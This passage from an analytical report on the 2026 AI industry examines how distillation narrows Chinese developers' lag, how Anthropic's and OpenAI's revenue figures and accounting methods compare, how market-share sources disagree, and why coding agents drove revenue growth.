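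Anthropic can see the accounts and the prompts, so its counts are good evidence that somebody collected the data, but it can't see how the data affected the models trained on it. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and gains from tighter restrictions on them. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that the accusations were a "kick away the ladder" tactic. He correctly added that distillation is common across the industry, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

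The US agencies made the strongest claim about distillation, describing it, according to CyberScoop, as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, October 2026) noted that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

In small experiments, weak models have made large gains by training on the output of stronger ones. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems rose to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained on the answers alone. On harder competition problems, it scored 11% when trained on the answers alone, and the worked solutions added at most five percentage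 points.

A student model that is already good may gain nothing from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's score on competition math went from 68.4% to 67.8%, and its coding score fell by three points. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data and left only the answers, the math score dropped to 31.4%. That helps explain why developers hide their models' reasoning and why others try to extract it. Both studies used models far smaller than Kimi or Claude, so the exact figures don't apply to those models.

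*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that an eight-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 million hours of chip time to train from scratch and about 622 hours to train by distillation. The lower figure leaves out the teacher model, which someone had to pay to train, but a follower using a competitor's model as the teacher pays only for the API.

Epoch examines how distillation affects general ability. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into smaller Qwen models. The 32-billion version scored 94.3% on the competition math test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% against 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. The 1.5-billion version scored 83.9% in math but only 33.8% in science. Distillation seems to pass on a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. From this and a few similar comparisons, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation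 can replace several times as much compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times as much.

The people who train these models mostly see distillation as a way to start post-training. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from Zyphra, a startup that itself distills from other models. He says the copied data gives the model a starting point, and the big gains come later from reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, which text from Claude can't replace, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

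Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own. He thinks distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. He writes that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but could help later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), however, mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

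The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation matters more than this. A Chinese developer that uses American servers to generate data keeps its own scarce chips free for other work, and once its model is public, other Chinese developers can learn from it without using an American one. This is a good point, and it is consistent with Lambert's remarks. In February he had called distillation a shortcut to more compute, since getting around a ban on API access is easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

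The White House said in an April 2026 memo that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals and look comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

ByteDance is a rough comparison case because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch guesses that ByteDance used compute inefficiently on its Doubao Pro model, as expected if distillation saves compute. But Epoch thinks xAI's Grok models were inefficient too, so the ByteDance case is weak evidence.

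### The formula against the estimates

The mechanisms can be checked together by comparing the lag that compute alone predicts with the lag that Epoch AI observes. Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so *R* is about 10 before accounting for any advantage followers have. In a count that predates the Kimi K3 models, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

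The leader's growth rate is harder to estimate. Based on Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4, compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. With threefold annual efficiency gains, effective compute grew twelvefold a year. GPT-5 used much less compute than Grok 4, and the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. The last row of the table assumes sixfold efficiency gains, in case the threefold figure is too low for recent years.

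| Leader's growth per year | Lag predicted when *R* is 10 | *R* implied by a seven-month lag | Follower's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8× (compute 1.6×, efficiency 3×) | 17.5 months | 2.5 | 4.0× |
| 12× (compute 4×, efficiency 3×) | 11.1 months | 4.3 | 2.3× |
| 24× (compute 4×, efficiency 6×) | 8.7 months | 6.4 | 1.6× |

These figures suggest that followers' combined advantages, including distillation, are equivalent to having 1.6 to four times as much compute. That fits the lower end of Epoch's guess about distillation. The check is rough because the spending ratio comes from two companies in one year, while the seven-month gap is based on the best Chinese model at each date, regardless of which company made it.

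The formula fits Moonshot badly. At twelvefold growth, the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro would mean that Moonshot had almost two-thirds of the leader's effective compute. Nothing known about Moonshot's resources suggests that it had that much. Lambert also finds it "surprising" that closed models have not pulled further ahead given the difference in compute, according to 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. Factors that the formula leaves out probably explain part of the mismatch.

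The cost of a final training run leaves out failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI used documents from MiniMax's and Z.ai's stock market listings to compare their spending on research computing with the cost of their final training runs, and the final runs were much the smaller part. So even companies that copy pay for a lot of trial and error. DeepSeek's failure with Huawei's chips delayed it by months, which no growth rate would have predicted.

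The formula also ignores how long leaders hold back finished models, so the measured lag is too short. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training, according to SemiAnalysis, and Anthropic probably finished Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable.

The assumption of smooth growth fails when developers change methods. OpenAI's first reasoning models gained far more than their extra compute would suggest, so *R* jumped suddenly. It could also fall quickly, because the first reinforcement learning runs were small enough for followers to match. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up this training at the same pace for only one or two years. When a leader's growth slows like that, followers have a chance to catch up until someone finds the next method.

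Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores near the maximum. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis' combination of early tests, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. By then o1-preview had been out for three months, and those tests were too easy to show what it could do.

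## How market position is measured

Market position has no common scale comparable to the ECI. A developer can lead in revenue, share of customers' spending, tokens processed or number of users. In August and September 2026, no single developer led on all of these measures.

### Revenue and profit

Recognized revenue is the money a developer has earned by delivering its service during a period. If a customer pays $1,200 on July 1 for a year's subscription, the developer receives all the cash that day but recognizes $100 a month, or $300 in the third quarter.

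Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two. A developer with $400 million of metered sales in 28 days and $100 million a month from subscriptions would have a run rate of $5.2 billion plus $1.2 billion, or $6.4 billion.

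When a company is growing fast, its run rate is far above its recognized revenue. Anthropic recognized $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is $46 billion at an annual rate. Revenue was up 144% from the first quarter, so if sales rose at a steady pace, June alone brought in about $5 billion, for a run rate of about $60 billion. That fits the figure of more than $65 billion in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), published in mid-August.

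A run rate also assumes that customers will keep buying, but many of Anthropic's customers have made no long-term commitment. The research firm Sacra estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that the company's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. A month earlier, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognize, about two months of sales at that rate.

Profit is what remains after costs, so it depends on which costs a company counts. For the first half of 2026, Parekh and Rijo give four results for Anthropic:

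| Measure | Result | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | +$3.9 billion | Counts cash from running the business, not paper gains and losses |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6 billion | Leaves out employees' pay in shares, which came to $2.2 billion |
| Operating income | −$0.7 billion | Includes pay in shares |
| Net income | −$80.7 billion | Adds financing, including the paper loss on convertible notes |

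Operating income is the fairest of the four measures for judging whether sales cover the cost of the business, because it deducts pay in shares, which is a real cost to shareholders. Anthropic followed a profitable second quarter with an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

### Spending, usage and users

Market share can be measured by spending, usage or the proportion of firms that pay each developer, and these measures can put different developers ahead. In an invented market of four firms, one pays developer A $90 for 30 million tokens, two each pay developer B $10 for 20 million tokens, and the fourth pays nobody. A has 82% of the spending, but B has 57% of the usage, and half of the firms pay B while a quarter pay A.

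A developer's share of spending can differ from its share of usage because prices differ. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly report on business AI, gives open-weight models 19% of usage but 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same customers, closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per token as open-weight models. A developer that halves its prices can therefore gain usage while losing share of spending.

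User counts depend on the period they cover. If a million people each open an app once a month, it has a million monthly users but only about 250,000 weekly ones. By Sacra's figures, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. ChatGPT's audience was probably much larger, since everyone who uses it in a given week also counts as a monthly user.

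Paying users are usually a small part of the total. If 5% of an app's 100 million users pay $20 a month, the app earns $1.2 billion a year from five million people. Spending also varies widely among paying customers. In the 12 months to September, about 11,900 customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $2.2 million each. Its roughly 40 million smaller customers spent about $230 each on average.

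### Gross and net accounting

Anthropic and OpenAI also record sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of tokens from a cloud provider and the developer's share is $20. Under gross accounting, the developer books $100 of revenue and an $80 expense. Under net accounting, it books $20 of revenue and no expense.

Suppose the developer also sells $100 of tokens directly and has $60 of other costs. Its revenue is $200 under gross accounting and $120 under net accounting, but its profit is $60 either way. Gross accounting therefore makes the company look larger but lowers its profit margin from 50% to 30%.

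The choice depends on whether the developer is the principal or the agent in the sale. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, according to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic considers itself the principal and books the whole payment. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, according to Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). US accounting rules allow both treatments. The $20 in the example is roughly what OpenAI kept from such a sale, according to people who spoke to Semafor.

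Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of inflating its run rate through gross accounting. Gross accounting does raise the figure, but the effect seems modest. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. In early September, when the reported run rates were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, a reduction of that size would still have left Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

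### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, which would have put it close to Anthropic. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $50 billion at the end of September. Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*) explained that the higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's gross method of counting revenue to OpenAI.

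Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion revenue figure for OpenAI came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an event, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to a single investor, who estimated it after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

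That growth rate suggests a simpler explanation for the error. Applying 70% growth to the last published figure, $40 billion for mid-August, gives $68 billion. But that figure was for the middle of the period, not the start, and it included income from Microsoft's Azure sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives a run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June.

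OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. If the run rate rose steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion, quarterly revenue would be about $9.7 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports roughly $10 billion. The same growth ending at $70 billion would have produced about $13.6 billion.

This check can't rule out $70 billion as a gross figure, because OpenAI's quarterly revenue is net. But gross reporting would add $20 billion only if sales through partners reached $25 billion a year, assuming OpenAI keeps a fifth of each sale. Semafor's source said, apparently some months earlier, that gross reporting could add at most $8 billion.

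Anthropic recognized $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Subtracting 6% to 10% to get a net figure leaves $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion, more than one and a half times OpenAI's net revenue. If the $70 billion was right, customers spent much closer amounts on the two developers' models. Net revenue is a better measure of how much a developer can put toward its next model, while gross revenue is a better measure of customer spending.

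Bloomberg reported on October 9 that OpenAI expects its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The $70 billion in an article about OpenAI may therefore be either September's disputed estimate or this forecast for December.

### Where the figures come from

Company filings are the most reliable source because a company faces legal penalties for misstating its revenue in a prospectus and none for a flattering leak. However, the US securities regulator does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and auditors normally examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones. Few developers publish useful filings. Anthropic's registration took effect on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but OpenAI has no public filing yet. Alphabet's and Meta's accounts cover much larger businesses, so the income from their models is hard to isolate.

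Adding up AI companies' revenues can overstate customer spending, even when each company's figure is accurate. If a programmer pays a coding app $20 and the app pays Anthropic $12 for tokens, the two companies report $32 of revenue from $20 of customer spending. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that removes this double counting and puts the generative AI industry's run rate at about $175 billion in June 2026.

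Menlo Ventures surveys nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies. A yes-or-no question put to 400 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Estimates of spending shares are less certain, because a few large buyers can move them and respondents may not know their exact bills. Menlo's best-known figures cover only API spending, which leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and owns part of OpenRouter, whose data it uses. Anthropic's accounts support the general picture that it is well ahead in metered sales to businesses, but Menlo's exact percentages deserve less trust than its rankings.

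Ramp provides company cards and pays invoices, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI index measures the share of them that pay each developer. The sample includes more than 70,000 US organizations, many of them in technology (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). The index doesn't cover large companies that use other expense systems, and it doesn't count free tools or employees' personal accounts. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud is probably recorded as a customer of Amazon.

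The index also gives a firm with one $20 subscription the same weight as one that spends $2 million. Its percentages aren't market shares, because a firm can pay several developers. In July, nearly 44% of firms paid Anthropic and around 40% paid OpenAI, but only about 56% paid for any AI. So at least about 28% paid both, which is half of all the paying firms.

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose and publishes weekly figures for tokens and spending. These figures are timely and come from real use. But developers who sign up probably want to switch models easily, so the figures are likely to overstate how fast the wider market moves. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States. OpenRouter also warns that tokens do not translate directly into users or spending. In one week of August, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third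 by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ninth.

VentureBeat runs monthly surveys of people who choose AI products for their companies. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) uses the August survey, which covered the software companies use to coordinate their agents and had 169 qualified respondents from organizations with at least 100 employees. The respondents chose to take part, and a disproportionate number came from mid-sized companies outside technology. The leading platform changed in almost every round, from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, Microsoft in July and OpenAI in August. Few companies rebuild their systems every month, so most of that movement probably reflects differences in who answered.

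### Different leaders in the same weeks

The third quarter of 2026 shows how far the sources can diverge:

| Measure | Source | Period | Leader | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue | Company accounts, Blake | Third quarter | Anthropic, $17.0 billion | OpenAI, about $10 billion |
| Share of firms that pay | Ramp | August | Anthropic, 43.8% | OpenAI, 39.8% |
| Main platform for agents | VentureBeat | August | OpenAI, 33% | Google, 24% |
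| Spending through OpenRouter | OpenRouter | Week of September 7 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Spending on a single model | Ramp | September | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable |

Some of these results are compatible. Anthropic sells Opus and Sonnet models as well as Fable, so Astra could pass Fable while Ramp's customers still spent more with Anthropic overall. OpenRouter's figure covers a single week, in which OpenAI passed Anthropic for the first time since February 2024. The revenue figure is an average over 13 weeks, which may not show a change of leader near the end of the quarter.

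VentureBeat's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Only 11% of its respondents named Anthropic's platform as their main one, in a month when Ramp found more firms paying for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The most likely explanation is that a company can pay for Claude and still coordinate its agents with another developer's software. Sampling error could account for OpenAI's nine-point lead over Google, since even a random sample of this size would leave an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. OpenAI's 22-point lead over Anthropic is too large to be sampling error, but a skewed sample could explain it.

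Changes within one source are usually more informative than differences between sources, if the source keeps tracking the same kind of customer. Ramp comes closest to doing so, but even its short-term trends are unreliable. In late August, its partial figures for the quarter showed OpenAI growing faster than Anthropic. Two weeks later, its full August figures showed Anthropic growing slightly faster. New models often appear first in OpenRouter's data because its users can switch by changing a setting, while a large company with a negotiated contract may take months to switch or never do so.

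## Coding agents

Better models have led to revenue faster in programming than in any other use of AI. Menlo Ventures puts business spending on AI coding tools at $34.0 billion as of September 2026, 7.7 times the figure a year earlier. That is 44% of what businesses spend on AI applications. Chatbots, the next largest category, account for $25.0 billion.

Most of the growth in coding spending went to the companies that make the models. Menlo estimates that spending on the developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while the rest of the coding market grew from about $3.5 billion to $10 billion. The developers' share therefore rose from just under a quarter to 70%. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, attributes all $24 billion to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so Google's coding agent, Antigravity, must still be small.

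These amounts look like run rates. Menlo puts business spending with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at $122.7 billion, but Anthropic, which has the largest share of API spending, recognized only $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year. If Menlo's figures for last year are full-year totals, comparing the two years somewhat exaggerates the growth.

### Why coding came first

SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* cites Menlo's 2025 survey, in which coding took $4 billion, or 55%, of company departments' AI spending, compared with $730 million for IT operations. SaaStr expects AI to struggle wherever its benefit is hard to quantify. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the rivalry between the two agents, argues that programmers can tell more easily than other office workers whether an agent has finished the job,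 because they already have a clear task, code and test results.

An invented example shows the value of easy checking. A person paid $100 an hour needs two hours to do a task, and an agent's attempt costs $5. If the attempt fails, the person does the task by hand. A programmer with good automatic tests might need 12 minutes to check the attempt, which costs $20. An analyst checking a market study might have to redo much of the research, which takes 90 minutes and costs $150.

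| Agent's success rate | Average cost with 12 minutes of checking | Average cost with 90 minutes of checking | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $85 | $215 | $200 |
| 90% | $45 | $175 | $200 |

The weaker agent saves the programmer money but costs the analyst money. Raising the success rate from 70% to 90% saves $40 a task, eight times the price of an attempt, so the programmer should pay double for the better model. The analyst would gain the same $40 but would have trouble telling the two agents apart. However, tests check only what someone thought to test, so programmers still have to read important changes.

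Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots. If an agent works in 40 steps, and each step adds 5,000 tokens of files, commands and results to the record it rereads, it reads 200,000 tokens at the last step and 4.1 million over the whole job. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Sacra, so the reading alone would cost about $16 before discounts for text the model has already read, compared with a cent or two for a typical chatbot question. Office workers spend much less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users of Claude who don't write code average under $75 a month.

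High bills can also drive customers away. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organizations have already pulled back. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, under 4% of third-quarter sales.

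Programmers can also easily try a rival by giving it the same task and running the same tests. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. Rojas disagrees, arguing that once a team has built its review process, test suite and internal tools around one assistant, switching gets expensive. He gives no figures, and a test suite works the same way whichever agent wrote the code. His point is stronger for agents that companies have built into the automated systems that test and release their software.

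### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

Google did not start the boom in coding agents, although its Gemini 3 Pro scored almost four points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models came out at about the same time, with Opus 4.5 released on November 24, 2025. The gap was probably real, because Opus 4.5's score in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, 149.62, is below the lower bound of Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval, 150.88.

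Yet Menlo dates the rise of agents to the release of Opus 4.5. On OpenRouter, agent traffic tripled in the week after the release and overtook human traffic in early February 2026. Since then, agent traffic has grown 37-fold and human traffic fivefold.

One possible explanation is that the index does not capture the ability to carry out long tasks. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99%, it does so 61% of the time. SemiAnalysis writes that most experts say the era of agents began with Opus 4.5 because it was reliable.

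However, SemiAnalysis also tested models on software engineering, web research and other long tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5, so a better index of long-task ability might have put Anthropic first for a couple of weeks, but probably not all winter.

The index may still understate how good Anthropic's models are at programming. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports a score of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The two models were level on the ECI. This is weak evidence about Opus 4.5 because it came out six months before Opus 4.8, and SemiAnalysis considers the test flawed.

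PitchBook credits Claude Code more than the benchmark for Anthropic's strong position, and SemiAnalysis agrees that the product mattered. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its files and tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Anthropic had been improving Claude Code since its preview in February 2025. OpenAI's Codex followed that April, and SemiAnalysis says it was comparatively crude at the time of Opus 4.5. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese history of the product, says OpenAI treated Codex as a research project, with few resources and poor support for Windows.

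Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, even though GPT-5.2 Pro ranked first on the ECI at the time. This gap is the best evidence that a developer with a leading model also needs a good product to attract programmers.

Claude Code can't explain why the boom began in late November, though, because it had been on general sale for six months. A jump within a week suggests a new model. OpenRouter's customers can also use the models it sells in software of their choice, so its traffic doesn't depend on Claude Code alone. Menlo doesn't say how much of the extra traffic went to Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro was also new at the time.

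A third possible explanation is timing. Agents may have become good enough to trust around then, when Anthropic already had the customers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* summarizes a Menlo survey from November 2025 in which Anthropic had 54% of the coding category. AI developers' own agents made up less than a quarter of coding spending at that point, so the 54% must mostly reflect Claude models running inside other companies' tools. Many programmers could therefore get the improvement in Opus 4.5 without changing how they worked. Opus 4.5 scored 5.3 points above Opus 4.1, which was less than four months old. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that is about a doubling of the length of task a model can handle.

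Most of the revenue came after the winter. According to Patience, Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion a year later, or about 20% a month. At that pace it would have reached about $22 billion by the end of May 2026, but by then it had passed $47 billion. Between February and April it rose from $14 billion to $30 billion, and Claude Code accounted for nearly half of the increase. By that time Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6, which was within a fraction of a point of the top score on the index.

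Anthropic therefore earned most of the money from the boom at a time when its best model was about as capable as any competitor's, so Opus 4.5 is less of an exception than it seems. Most likely, Opus 4.5 made agents reliable enough for everyday programming, and Anthropic had the product and customers to benefit. Google had the higher-scoring model but no coding agent as popular as Anthropic's.

Coding also brought Anthropic new business customers. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?* reports a survey by Enterprise Technology Research in which the share of companies using Claude and planning to keep it rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. The survey firm attributes much of the rise to coding assistants.

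### Claude Code against Codex in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which 虎嗅网 describes as more than 10% ahead of Opus 4.6 on the main programming tests, and a desktop app in which one person can run several agents at once. In April it gave Codex the ability to operate other programs on the user's computer. In June it added tools for particular office jobs and offered free usage. Because these changes came so close together, it isn't possible to tell from the growth that followed how much was due to the better model.

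The table combines figures from DoNews, 虎嗅网 and 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). The July and August revenue figures are estimates by the data firm TickerTrends.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code's run rate | Codex's active users |
|---|---|---|
| January | – | About 600,000 |
| February | About $2.5 billion | Under 1 million |
| End of March | Over $6 billion | – |
| End of April | Over $10 billion | – |
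| June | Over $14 billion | Over 5 million |
| Mid-July | $14.4 billion | 9 million, with ChatGPT Work |
| August | $15.1 billion | 20 million, with ChatGPT Work |

The last two user counts are much less reliable than the earlier ones. On July 9 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. From then on it counted Codex and ChatGPT Work users together. 凤凰网 points out that OpenAI didn't define an "active" user in July. Some of the new users were probably ChatGPT customers who had opened the feature for the first time.

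Anthropic still took the threat seriously, and both companies were giving away compute to win programmers. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement of seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI was suspending limits for subscribers, although traffic had reached about twice its previous peak and its engineers were struggling to keep the service stable.

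Claude Code's run rate barely changed in July. According to TickerTrends, Claude Code grew by 5.2% and Codex by 20.8% over the four weeks to August 10. In DoNews's view, Anthropic had already signed up the developers who were easiest to convert. During the same period, Mowshowitz saw users turning against the newest Opus models.

Claude Code was probably still well ahead in revenue. If it earned at a rate of $15 billion to $16 billion in September, Menlo's total of $24 billion leaves $8 billion to $9 billion for Codex, a split of roughly two to one. The estimate is rough because Menlo counts only business customers, while TickerTrends may include individual subscribers. If it does, Codex's share would be larger.

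OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). But OpenAI's total run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (2026). Codex can't have added much revenue in October and November unless some other part of the business shrank.

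Claude Code also led counts of published code in the autumn. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks coding agents' contributions to public GitHub repositories. It attributed 77% of 136.1 million contributions to Claude Code in late August and 83% of 225.8 million on December 1, which implies that Claude Code produced about nine-tenths of those added in between.

The true share is lower, because Amplifying counts Codex's work in pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes), and one pull request often contains many commits (saved changes). Most companies' code is also private. If Amplifying counted the same way both times, the rise from August to December is better evidence than the share itself, and it suggests that Codex's summer surge did not continue at Claude Code's expense.

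### What the independent toolmakers kept

The other companies that sell coding tools lost most of their market share but nearly tripled their sales, to about $10 billion. Rojas names Cursor, Cognition, Factory and Lovable, which builds apps from a description, as the leaders. Menlo also says companies founded around AI take 96% of coding spending. The remaining 4%, about $1.4 billion, goes to older software companies, leaving startups like Cursor with about $8.7 billion.

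*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, finds that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot is still the leading coding tool in large companies, and that 65% of them prefer to buy from established suppliers when they can. Copilot's lead seems to contradict the figures above, but both could be right, since a company can give Copilot to all its programmers for a modest fee and spend far more on a few teams' use of Claude Code.

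Toolmakers spend part of their revenue on the models inside their products, often buying them from Anthropic or OpenAI, which also compete with them. Open-weight models can lower this cost. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This gives Cursor more control over its costs and the model's behavior while it keeps its relationship with programmers.

However, Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. This gives xAI a way to sell Grok to the programmers who already use Cursor, if Grok becomes good enough.

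## Business use beyond coding

Better models have brought in less money from office work than from programming. Business spending on chatbots and office assistants roughly tripled in the year to September 2026, to $25.0 billion, according to Menlo Ventures, while spending on coding tools grew more than twice as fast. Spending on all other AI applications, from customer service to healthcare, totals about $18 billion.

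The companies that make the models also receive most of the spending on AI assistants. Menlo counts $9.5 billion spent on assistants from other suppliers. If that figure covers the same products as the $25.0 billion total, the developers' own assistants, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude, receive about $15.5 billion, or 62%, compared with the developers' 70% share in coding.

Office workers use far fewer tokens than coding agents, which limits how much a developer can earn from them by offering a better model. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If each spent $75 a month, which is more than Anthropic's average for business users who don't write code, Deloitte would pay about $420 million a year, or half a percent of Anthropic's run rate. Larger sums would have to come from customers handing over whole pieces of work to the model. Sacra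 mentions a project in which PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days.

### Shares of API spending

Companies also buy models through APIs and build them into their own systems. Menlo estimates that Anthropic has pulled ahead in its share of this spending and Google has fallen back. The mid-2025 figures may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, because they come from an earlier Menlo survey that BigDATAwire, a data-industry news site, described as measuring usage rather than spending.

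| Developer | Mid-2025 | 2025 report | September 2026 | Implied sales growth since the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 40% | 55% | 7.4× |
| OpenAI | 25% | 27% | 31% | 6.2× |
| Google | 20% | 21% | 9% | 2.3× |
| All others | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2.3× |

The last column assumes that API spending grew 5.4-fold, the growth Menlo reports for total business spending on AI. On that assumption, Google's API sales more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half.

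These shares include coding, because toolmakers buy models through APIs, so they do not cleanly measure business use beyond coding. Menlo's interpretation is that "money follows capability," at least for now. Menlo partner Deedy Das adds that no company's lead is permanent (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

a16z found a very different market in January 2026. In its survey, OpenAI had about 56% of what large companies spent on models. The same buyers expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. a16z questioned 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue and left out coding startups, which buy many tokens. Each survey also came from an investor in the company that it put first, since a16z owns part of OpenAI and Menlo part of Anthropic.

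In the a16z survey, OpenAI led in general chatbots, searching company documents and customer support, all uses that companies adopted early. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives said its models had improved quickly. Google did well in most kinds of work except coding.

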